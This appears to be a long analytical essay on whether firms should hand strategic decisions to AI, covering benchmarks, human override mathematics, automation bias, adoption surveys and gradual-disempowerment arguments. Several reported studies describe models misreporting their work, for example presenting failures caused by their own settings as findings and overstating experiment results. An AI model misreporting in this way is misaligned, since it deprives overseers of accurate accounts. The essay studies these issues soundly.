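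The comparison with people is rough because the students had been studying this dilemma in class, which probably helped them, and they played unsupervised. The models tested are also all at least a year old. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and the bias towards the old business may have disappeared or got worse in these newer models. Weaknesses can disappear quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. But a video game is far easier to improve at than running a battery company, because it can be played any number of times and each run ends in a clear win or loss.

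Newer models have also attempted longer stretches of unsupervised work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that 18 models worked through simulated nine-hour days in which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the models completed less than 20%. If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete five days in a row about 16% of the time. This is a harsh standard, since real businesses survive many bad days, but nine hours is also very short compared with the years over which a strategy plays out.

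### Ordinary work that needs judgment

Much of a strategist's job is ordinary office work, such as deciding what to investigate and noticing which findings matter. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, including planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment.

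In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget, which caps how much text a model can produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. The report would have looked fine to a manager who didn't check the settings.

Fable 5.2 beat October's top score about three weeks later, averaging 82% in November, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65% (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six models Hong tested met the employee standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any firm that plans to have an AI check its own decisions. Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which makes the test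 slightly unfair to AI.

Freelance work shows the same mix of quick progress and frequent failure. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of real freelance projects on which human judges rated the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in the July 2026 update. A firm that rejected AI because of the 2.5% score would have been relying on an outdated number within months, although the newer model still fell short on about five in six projects.

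None of these jobs involves strategic decisions that commit a company for years. Research into new AI methods is probably closer, because the researcher has to choose a direction without knowing whether it will work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which Owen and Bye could tell because they knew what the human method had achieved. A board that lets an AI set its strategy would have only the AI's write-up to judge by, with no such figure to compare it against.

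### Decisions without an answer key

All of these tests need a way to judge decisions, whether by money raised, a simulator's score, a share price or a list of grading criteria. The evidence therefore covers only decisions that somebody can eventually check. A firm tempted to delegate one that nobody can check has to guess how much of the evidence applies.

A model's results on one strategy test are a poor guide to its results on another, so a firm probably can't learn much from them about how the model would handle a decision that nobody can score. Gemini 2.5 Pro won the venture tournament and most of the GPT-5 family came close behind, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both did worse than the average student at running the battery company. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the best at running the battery company, but Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did badly in the tournament. Scores on general exams don't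 reliably predict strategic performance either. In the tournament, models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, tended to forecast better. In the battery company simulation, higher scores on a graduate-level science test went with better results among older models but worse results among the latest ones.

How serious this problem is depends on why the right answers are unknown. Sometimes it is because the decisions are rare. At the usual statistical standards, it takes roughly 150 scored decisions to tell someone who is right 60% of the time from someone tossing a coin, so a company that buys two businesses a year would need about 75 years. Researchers can pool deals from thousands of companies, as Qu and colleagues did, but that measures average skill across those deals, which may not apply to the deal a company is considering.

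Other decisions take too long to evaluate. A five-year forecast can't be scored until the end of 2031, and by then the firm will have replaced the model many times. Testing models on past decisions is faster, but the models may have read how those decisions turned out. Disguising the names worked for a teaching simulation, but it would be much harder to disguise a famous merger.

The hardest decisions to assess have no correct answer to check against. For example, nobody can see how a company that made an acquisition would have done without it. People may also disagree about what counts as success, as the scoring of the battery simulation shows. Simulated nuclear crises have the same problem, because their designers must decide which outcomes are good.

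Csaszar and colleagues propose two ways around this. One is to build "market engines", realistic simulations in which AI could practise strategy as robots practise movement in simulated physics. The other is to find ordinary benchmarks that track strategic foresight. Both would help with slow or rare decisions, but neither removes the problem. Nobody can check a market engine's prediction about a merger that never happened, whereas engineers can check simulated physics against real objects. And researchers can only show that a benchmark tracks foresight where they can already score foresight.

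An AI's failures on tasks people can check are better evidence of how it would handle an unverifiable decision than its successes are. Such a decision usually contains parts that people can verify: the facts, the arithmetic, the forecast for next quarter, and whether the AI gives the same recommendation when the options come in a different order. An AI that gets these wrong shouldn't be making the larger decision, but getting them right is only a minimum requirement. GPT-6 Astra's botched experiment is therefore a good reason for caution about delegating an acquisition to a similar model, while Gemini's 0.74 is only weak reassurance.

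People have no such record either. Boards trust chief executives with acquisitions on evidence that is hardly better. The three investors in the tournament had similar credentials, but their scores ranged from 0.45 down to almost zero, and there was no way to know beforehand whom to trust. We therefore can't assume that people make unverifiable decisions well, but this only means we know as little about their judgment as about AI's. There are still reasons to be more careful with AI. A board can dismiss an executive. Different executives also tend to make different mistakes, whereas the GPT-5 variants, apart from the smallest, produced rankings that correlated at 0.80 or more with one another. Rivals that gave the same decision to the same model would often be wrong together, and even when the model was right, neither would have much of an edge over the other.

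A firm that gives more weight to the tournament and a rival that gives more to the battery simulation could therefore reach very different estimates of *L*, and neither could prove the other wrong.

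## How much of the benefit can AI advice give, and does it stay advice?

Two firms that disagree about how often an AI makes mistakes can avoid having to settle the question by taking its advice but making the decisions themselves. The benefit they lose by not delegating depends on what makes delegation valuable.

| Part of the value | What advice supplies | What requires authority |
|---|---|---|
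| Better information | Nearly all of it, if the person reads and believes it | Nothing further |
| Consistency | Some, since every case gets the same analysis | The rest, since people depart from the analysis unevenly |
| Speed | Faster analysis | Acting before a person has responded |
| Saved attention | Hours of research and drafting | The time people spend on review |
| Credible commitment | None | All of it, since rivals must believe that nobody will step in |

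When a company buys another, most of the value of using AI comes from better information about which business to buy and how much to pay. Negotiations last months, so the board can spend a few days reading the advice without losing much. In reordering stock, by contrast, most of the value comes from letting AI place the orders itself, because nobody can usefully review ten thousand a day. Advice therefore works best for many of the decisions that a cautious plan would hand to AI late. A response to a missile attack is an exception, because minutes count and a government may want its enemy to believe that retaliation is automatic.

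In the two-firm game, a firm gained 3 by delegating alone and lost 5 by falling behind. Suppose both firms now take AI advice that gives them three-quarters of the advantage of delegating. Delegating then adds only the remaining quarter, so the gain falls to 0.75 and the loss to 1.25. Let *L* be the extra expected loss from removing the person. For a firm with an *L* of 2, the advice changes the better choice from delegating to holding back, whatever its rival does.

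The three-quarters figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one for a strategic decision. The example also assumes that removing the person does harm. If people mostly overrule the AI when it's right, *L* is negative and the firm does better without them.

### When the right to override adds value

Take a series of yes-or-no decisions. The AI is right 80% of the time, and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. The person sees each recommendation and can overrule it. With only two options, an override is correct exactly when the AI was wrong. If the person overrules a share *r* of the recommendations, and a share *q* of those overrides are correct, then

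accuracy = 80% + *r* × (2*q* − 1)

because each correct override repairs an error and each incorrect one spoils a good decision. The right to override adds value if *q* is above 50% and destroys value if it is below. For 100 decisions and 10 overrides:

| Overrides that are correct | Errors repaired | Good decisions spoiled | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 74 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 80 |
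| 70% | 7 | 3 | 84 |

If a person overrules the AI at random, 20% of the overrides will be correct, because the AI is wrong that often. Now suppose the person forms an independent view and overrules the AI whenever they disagree. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they will disagree on 44 decisions in 100. The person will be right in 12 of those and the AI in 32, so only 27% of the overrides will be correct. Accuracy falls to 60%, which is what the firm would have had without the AI.

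A rival that let the AI decide every case would be right 80% of the time. If a person overruled the AI at every disagreement, accuracy would fall by 20 points, to 60%. If the person could always tell in which of the 44 disagreements the AI was wrong, and overruled it only then, accuracy would rise by 12 points, to 92%, because the person and the AI are both wrong in only 8 cases out of 100.

This changes when some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose the AI proposes 100 deals, 80 good and 20 bad, and the person can veto any of them. A good deal earns 1 and a bad one loses 3. Approving everything earns 80 − 60 = 20. A person who is right 60% of the time and vetoes every deal they dislike lets through 48 good deals and 8 bad ones, which earns 48 − 24 = 24. The firm does better with the veto, even though 32 of the 44 vetoes are mistakes. Vetoes now pay if more than 25% of them are correct,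 or in general if

*q* > gain from a good deal / (gain from a good deal + loss from a bad one)

This is a strong argument for human approval of irreversible decisions. The reviewer doesn't have to be better than the AI if a disaster is much worse than a missed opportunity. But the argument only covers vetoes, because a person who can also order an action the AI advised against may cause a disaster.

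The shop can calculate *q* from last month's orders, but a board that vetoes one deal a year can't.

### What happened when people could overrule the machine

Some of the first good evidence on overrides comes from hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that began using a test to grade applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Recruits stayed about 15% longer after the firms adopted the test, but managers who made more exceptions to its ranking ended up with recruits who left sooner.

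Judges deciding whom to release before trial did little better. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used a simulation to estimate that an algorithm could have cut crime by released defendants in New York by up to 25% without jailing more people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied real overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025). They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of those judges did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

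The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes suggestive evidence from only 62 judges that the better ones are more skilled at picking out what matters from information the algorithm doesn't use. A court could in principle reserve the right to override for those judges, but only because it can score them, and a board has no way to identify its own best 10%.

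The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, and results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something. The venture tournament fits this pattern, since Csaszar and colleagues got a worse ranking when they merged the best model's ranking with the best investor's.

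Medical trials have compared doctors working alone, doctors using AI, and AI working alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, which isn't a significant difference, even though GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the unaided doctors.

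A later trial by the same group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested 92 doctors on decisions about patient care rather than diagnosis. These decisions are closer to strategy because the cases often have several defensible answers. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but took about two minutes longer per case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so advice gave them nearly all of the AI's benefit in this trial. GPT-4 is now long out of date, and a stronger model would leave doctors with fewer errors to catch.

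Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI reduced radiologists' workload without making the diagnosis. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk and used the score to assign it to one radiologist or the usual two. Radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do, and 29% more cancers were detected in the AI group. The hospital had delegated the decision about how much human attention each scan deserved, and it could check that decision against later diagnoses.

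Only a few experiments have tested AI advice on business strategy. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026) had 348 people with experience of strategy decisions watch two Kickstarter pitch videos and say which start-up would do better. Some had help from a GPT-4o chatbot, and some had only three minutes to evaluate each start-up.

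| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% chose correctly | 66% chose correctly |
| Time limit | 54% chose correctly | 65% chose correctly |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the AI did change how people thought. Without a time limit, those who used it considered about nine kinds of factor instead of four. They also felt more overloaded with information, felt less ownership of their analysis, and reported more time pressure even when they had no deadline.

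The experiment by Kanis and colleagues could easily have missed a real benefit from AI, though they call their findings a cautionary case for its use in strategy. With a time limit, the margin of error runs from about 4 points worse with AI to 25 points better. Everyone judged the same two start-ups, a water filter bottle that succeeded and a charging device that failed, so participants who simply liked water bottles would have appeared to have foresight. The researchers also told the chatbot to list pros and cons using only the videos, so they tested AI as a note-taking tool, whereas the models in the venture tournament made forecasts.

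AI advice may also help weak decision-makers and harm strong ones. *Leveling Up or Leveling Down?*, a study of business school exams under time pressure, found that access to generative AI raised the marks of low performers and lowered those of high performers. The weak students copied the chatbot's output, while the strong ones struggled to process so much text, which disrupted their own analysis. If executives respond the same way, a firm with good strategists has less to gain from AI advice than competitors with weaker ones.

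### How advice turns into a decision

When a recruiter picks from an AI's shortlist, the AI has already rejected everyone else. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the executive Tony Bader describes how software can settle much of a decision before anyone approves it, by ranking the options, summarising the evidence and presenting one option as the default. Disagreeing takes extra work and deadlines are close, so people get used to agreeing.

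Suppose an AI screens 100 possible acquisitions and shows the board three. The board may debate those three for weeks and overrule the AI's favourite, but no person chose to reject the other 97. If the best target was among them, the board won't find it, however carefully it deliberates. The company has therefore delegated a decision of some importance to the AI, though its records will attribute the whole decision to people.

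Volume has a similar effect. A person who reviews 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If the AI's output grows tenfold and the staff doesn't, that falls to about 14 seconds. A firm can therefore give up human review without ever deciding to, by buying more AI than its staff can check.

Even with enough time, people may rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies, which psychologists call automation bias. They may follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the system gave no warning. Reliable systems can make this bias worse. Earlier research found more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better AI may therefore not make review easier. If the AI in the override example improves from 80% to 90% accuracy, a reviewer who is right 60% of the time and overrules it at every disagreement will be correct in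 only 14% of overrides.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which might be wrong, and the person could change their own.

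In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and the public 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and experience with AI. Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when they knew the AI had been extensively tested and 4.6% when they knew it was still in testing, while the public changed answers at nearly the same rate in both cases.

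Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but they can't show that it does. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time most people had become more familiar with AI. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the public. The public's score is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation.

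People followed bad advice far more often in an experiment at the Wharton business school. *AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making* (Sneider, 2026) reports that the 1,372 participants followed the AI's wrong answers 80% of the time, and that AI made them more confident even though half of its answers were deliberately wrong. The tasks were too different to compare these results directly with the cadets' results. One difference that could matter is that everyone in the aircraft test had to answer before seeing the advice.

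### People also ignore good advice

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%, much more often than they accepted wrong advice. These figures are probably far too high, because they include anyone who received correct advice and didn't change their answer, seemingly even people who had been right from the start. The paper describes the comparison as covering only advice that contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 easy rounds with advice, and the comparison covers 516 of them.

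Other evidence for the same point is sounder. *Man and machine* describes one laboratory study in which algorithmic advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases, and another in which advice made people more accurate, but still much less accurate than the algorithm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises older experiments in which people stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still outperformed the human alternative. Kahn and colleagues note that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

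Too much trust and too much distrust don't cancel out. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* also describes a study by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. In terms of the override example, such monitors could have a lower *q* than someone who overrules at random, because they would overrule good recommendations and accept the worst ones.

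### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer who no longer does the work may lose the ability to judge it. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the months afterwards, the rate in examinations they did without AI was 22.4%. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

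Bader worries that junior employees will never learn judgment if they stop doing the work that teaches it, and that a firm may then have nobody fit to overrule the AI five years later. He offers no data, and it is too early for much to exist. The concern is greatest for strategy because strategists get so little practice to begin with.

Losing even a little skill can turn a useful veto into a harmful one. In the example with 100 deals, the person's vetoes increase the firm's earnings only if more than 25% of them are correct. At 60% accuracy, 27% are correct. If the person's accuracy drops below about 57%, the firm earns more by approving everything. The firm would then be right to remove the veto, but only because it had let the person's skill decay. Delegating would look sensible to an accountant reviewing the results, and would give rivals a reason to do the same.

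### How many firms let AI act without approval

Estimates of how many large organisations let AI act without routine human approval run from 10% to almost 60%, mostly because the surveys ask different questions. TCS (2026), an Indian technology services company, surveyed 1,333 senior leaders at large organisations in 25 countries. Only 10% let AI agents carry out decisions without human approval across multiple functions or business areas. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 decision-makers, also at large companies. Between 54% and 59%, depending on the type of AI, said that their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. A company whose only unsupervised AI is a customer service chatbot would count towards the second figure but not the first.

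A firm can also have AI agents without letting them decide. Genpact's *79% of Enterprises Report AI Agents in Production* (2026) reports that most enterprises have working agents, but in an earlier survey of 545 executives, Genpact and HFS Research found that nearly 80% of organisations still ran such systems under supervision. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesaler and 90% of retailers surveyed limited agents to looking things up. Yet 24% of retailers told TCS that they use AI for autonomous decisions, according to The Mainstream's *TCS global study identifies critical gaps in AI adoption among retailers*. Both retail results can be true if retailers count older software for stock and pricing as AI but not as agents.

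Firms don't seem to be moving steadily towards more delegation either. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers organisations that already use autonomous agents. The share that let AI make some changes to live software based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a large fall in one month is probably partly due to differences in who answered the survey. TCS and Genpact also sell AI services, so they have an interest in how companies see the market.

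None of these figures is about strategy. An executive who says AI acts without approval almost certainly means refunds or software updates, not buying a competitor. Like Anthropic's usage figures, the surveys can't show whether firms would keep to the cautious order for larger decisions.

De facto delegation is harder to count because the people doing it may not notice. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45% of decision-makers believed their staff used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability, and 37% said AI had created confusion about who owns a decision. Dayanand's *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* reports a Harris Poll of 800 executives in which 72% would approve critical decisions by AI agents even if they couldn't review the reasoning. In those firms, human approval would be little more than a formality. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives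 Control Investment Decisions* reports that 73% of 1,667 executives had identified decisions that need human oversight, but only 61% said decision rights over AI were clear and consistently applied.

The Vanson Bourne survey also contains direct evidence of competitive pressure. 87% of decision-makers said their AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91% of that group said their controls needed to be more effective. A firm can consistently want both, but faster authorisation is much easier to arrange than more effective controls.

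### Keeping review real

Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Sometimes the person should not intervene. US Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The Navy can justify that rule because it has launched many aircraft and sees within seconds whether each launch worked, whereas a board has no such record for acquisitions.

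Where a firm wants human judgment, the simplest safeguard is to have people write down their own view before they see the AI's. They can still defer to the AI too easily, but the firm will know how often they changed their minds and, for decisions it can score, whether they were right to. It can then let people overrule the AI only where their record is good.

A firm can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting a few bad recommendations among the real ones and counting how many they catch. Airports test security staff in the same way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays they examine. This works even for some decisions that can't be verified, since a deliberate error in a proposal's accounts is wrong whatever the merits of the deal. But reviewers who catch the planted errors may still miss a bad strategy with correct arithmetic.

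Bader would have companies record what the AI ranked, filtered and set as the default, and who approved the result. The board with three acquisition targets could then ask to see a few of the 97 rejected ones, chosen at random. He also wants employees to have the evidence and alternatives they need to disagree, and managers to treat overrides as something to learn from rather than as inefficiency. If only the people who overrule the AI have to explain themselves, most will stop overruling it.

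To keep their skill, people also need to do some of the work without AI, which means giving up part of the saving that made it attractive. How much these safeguards slow a company down depends on the decision. An acquisition takes months to negotiate, so directors can spend an afternoon writing down their own views first and lose almost nothing to a faster rival. A team that approves 200 payments a day can't do that for each one, so it would have to examine a sample properly and admit that it has delegated the rest.

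## Does the first to delegate keep an edge?

AI advice may give a cautious firm most of the benefit of delegating, but a rival that delegates could still gain an edge from the remainder. How much that matters depends on how long the lead lasts. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, expect it to last. They describe gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI suddenly seizing power. In their account, competition drives much of this process, because organisations that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that don't and are eventually replaced by them.

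For that to happen, four things have to be true:

- AI makes the decisions at least as well as the people overseeing it.
- Oversight costs an organisation more than it saves.
- The disadvantage is large and lasting enough to drive cautious organisations out, or to make them give up their caution.
- Nobody outside the contest, such as voters or regulators, stops it.

Test results support the claim about the quality of AI's decisions only where someone can score those decisions. The claim that oversight puts a cautious firm at a disadvantage depends on what the firm is competing against. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. A cautious firm can use such a team too. Oversight then puts it at a disadvantage only where removing the person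 from an AI-assisted decision would improve the result, which is likely for small payments and much less clear for acquisitions.

Firms can also survive while being much less efficient than their competitors. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), the economist Chad Syverson reports that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Less productive plants are more likely to close, but many survive for years. A firm that falls a few percent behind because its directors still choose its acquisitions may therefore earn less but stay in business.

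Even if cautious firms do lose, the loss of human control need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the goals and rules, or to take the authority back. Disempowerment is permanent only if no realistic way of restoring human influence remains. But a series of reasonable decisions could weaken the institutions that people would need to restore it. For example, a board that has let its strategists go can still revoke an AI's authority, but it may have nobody to take over the decisions.

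### Resistance from outside the market

The assumption that nobody pushes back has drawn the most detailed criticism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, AI weakens people's influence, which makes it easier to replace them with AI. He also expects resistance that counteracts this feedback, because people who lose jobs or autonomy organise against the cause. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers' union demanded limits on AI in 2023. The professionals AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than the textile workers.

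Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly. The European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States does, and China's government can control both the technology and the public debate about it. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. He calls such a reaction a "social singularity."

This makes smooth, worldwide displacement less likely but doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before anything interrupted them. He doesn't say under what conditions resistance would overcome competitive pressure. Uneven regulation can also help firms that delegate, because they can grow in lenient markets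 before entering stricter ones.

The best reply to Jedlička comes from David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues that competition produced democracy, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power became more productive and built better armies. If AI can do the work and the fighting, governments lose that reason to listen to their citizens. Strikes would also lose force, because they work by withdrawing labour that somebody needs, so citizens would have less power to resist a government that ignored them.

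A different objection, from *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, is that even if AI systems earned high incomes, people could tax more than half of that income and keep it for themselves. The essay predicts that economic power will become concentrated among some humans rather than pass to AI. This is plausible as long as governments still answer to people, which is the point in dispute. Taxing AI income also wouldn't protect a cautious firm, because a competitor's owners could let an AI choose the strategy and still keep all their wealth.

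Resistance is probably a weaker check on strategic delegation than on other uses of AI. People can see layoffs and protest against them, but they rarely see who or what made a company's strategic decisions.

### How quickly rivals can buy the same ability

If a firm's advantage comes from a publicly sold model, its rivals can buy the same model, often on the day of release. A longer lead requires a model that others can't get. Even then, rivals may only have to wait for an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

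Raschka (2026) measured that wait in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open model, the wait ran from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a combined index of tests to the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
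| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By 3 December 2026, the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, had grown to 93 days because nearly a month had passed without a better open model. Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Waiting needn't cost much either. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's developer charges half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, which scored only slightly higher on the index he cites.

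Other measurements suggest a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Public scores may therefore overstate how well open models perform. Raschka's figures also leave out models that developers have not released, which matters most for races among the developers.

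In the two-firm game, a three-month lead is worth very little. If a firm discounts the future at 10% a year, the first three months carry about 2.4% of the total weight it gives to the future. Even with *E* at zero, delegating first is worthwhile only if *L* is below 0.07. A five-year lead would raise that limit to about 1.1, and it would be 3 if the rival never responded. Rivals will often take longer than three months, since they have to notice the delegation and reorganise as well as get the model. But those delays come from management and secrecy, and having a better model does little to extend them.

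### What rivals can't buy

Management researchers have mostly reached the same conclusion about AI in general. Neshenko and Ryall (2026) explain in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* that a widely available technology is neither rare nor hard to copy, so it can't give a lasting advantage by itself. The advantage has to come from what a firm combines with it, such as its own data and routines.

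Private data is the clearest example. A retailer with ten years of records on its own customers can get better answers from the same model than a newcomer can. But the retailer has this advantage whether the AI decides or only advises.

The first firm to delegate could extend its lead if its AI improves with use. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes an area in which closed developers could pull ahead of open ones, possibly by training directly on users' feedback. A firm could similarly improve its pricing AI by letting it set thousands of prices and recording what sold. This works much less well for decisions that can't be verified, because they produce little usable feedback. A firm that uses AI only for advice can also learn from the same kind of results, provided it records what the AI recommended.

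A firm can also reinvest its extra profit. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one grows by 13% a year while its rival grows by 10%. After ten years, the first is 31% larger. If the rival matches the first firm's growth rate after three months, the first stays only 0.7% larger. Reinvestment preserves a lead, but it makes a large difference only if something else keeps the rival from catching up.

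The leader can sometimes stay ahead by moving to something new each time its rivals catch up. Interconnects describes this pattern among AI developers, where the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible while open models catch up on the old ones. A firm that tried this with delegation would have to keep handing new kinds of decisions to AI before its rivals did, and it would use up the easily checked ones first.

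Rivals can also copy a decision made by an AI without delegating their own. If an AI moves a company into a profitable market, competitors can see this and follow. Mistakes that surface late are harder for them to spot. A firm that has delegated acquisitions may report years of growth before the bad purchases show up in its accounts, and its rivals may have copied it by then. A cautious firm with enough cash can wait for the mistakes to appear, but one with heavy debts may not last that long.

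### How earlier first movers did

Being first has often helped businesses less than people assume. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used historical records to identify the first company in each of 50 product categories. Almost half of these pioneers had failed, and the pioneers' average market share was about 10%. The companies that led during a market's early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and did much better in the long run. Earlier studies had found large advantages for pioneers, partly because they surveyed surviving companies and relied on those companies' own accounts of whether they had been first.

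The same problem affects evidence about AI. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Adopting AI reduced productivity and profitability at first, especially in older businesses. Those that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster, but this could be measured only in firms that survived. An early adopter may therefore seem to be failing for several years before it pulls ahead, which makes it hard for a rival to know whether to follow.

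Golder and Tellis studied new products, and the manufacturers in the census data had adopted AI for industrial uses, so neither study measures the effect of delegating strategy. A firm can use AI throughout its business and still have a person make every important decision. To isolate the effect of delegation, researchers would have to compare firms that use the same AI for the same decision, some with human approval and some without. No such comparison seems to exist for strategy. The success of early AI adopters therefore doesn't show that firms gain by removing human approval.

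### When every firm delegates its strategy

Neshenko and Ryall know of no AI system that handles a company's strategy from start to finish, so they built a theoretical model of a market in which every firm uses one. The model shows what could happen to profits and new ideas once delegating no longer distinguishes one firm from another.

Each firm's AI works within an awareness frame, which consists of a list of business models it can choose from, a list of outcomes it can record, and a set of theories about which choices lead to which outcomes. The lists can have trillions of entries, but they are finite. In each period, the AI updates its confidence in each theory, forecasts the profit from each business model over a fixed number of periods, and adopts the one with the highest forecast. It observes only how its chosen business model performs, not how the others would have done.

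Neshenko and Ryall prove that the market eventually settles very close to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each AI makes the best choice given its forecasts and the results keep confirming those forecasts. Its beliefs about business models it has never tried can stay wrong forever. Firms keep using the same few business models and rarely try new ones, a pattern called strategic lock-in. They may still launch new products, because a business model can include product development.

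One example has two firms that each choose how much to produce. The more they produce in total, the lower the price.

| Output of firms A and B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 and 22.5 | 55 | 1,013 | 1,013 |
| 30 and 22.5 | 47.5 | 1,125 | 844 |
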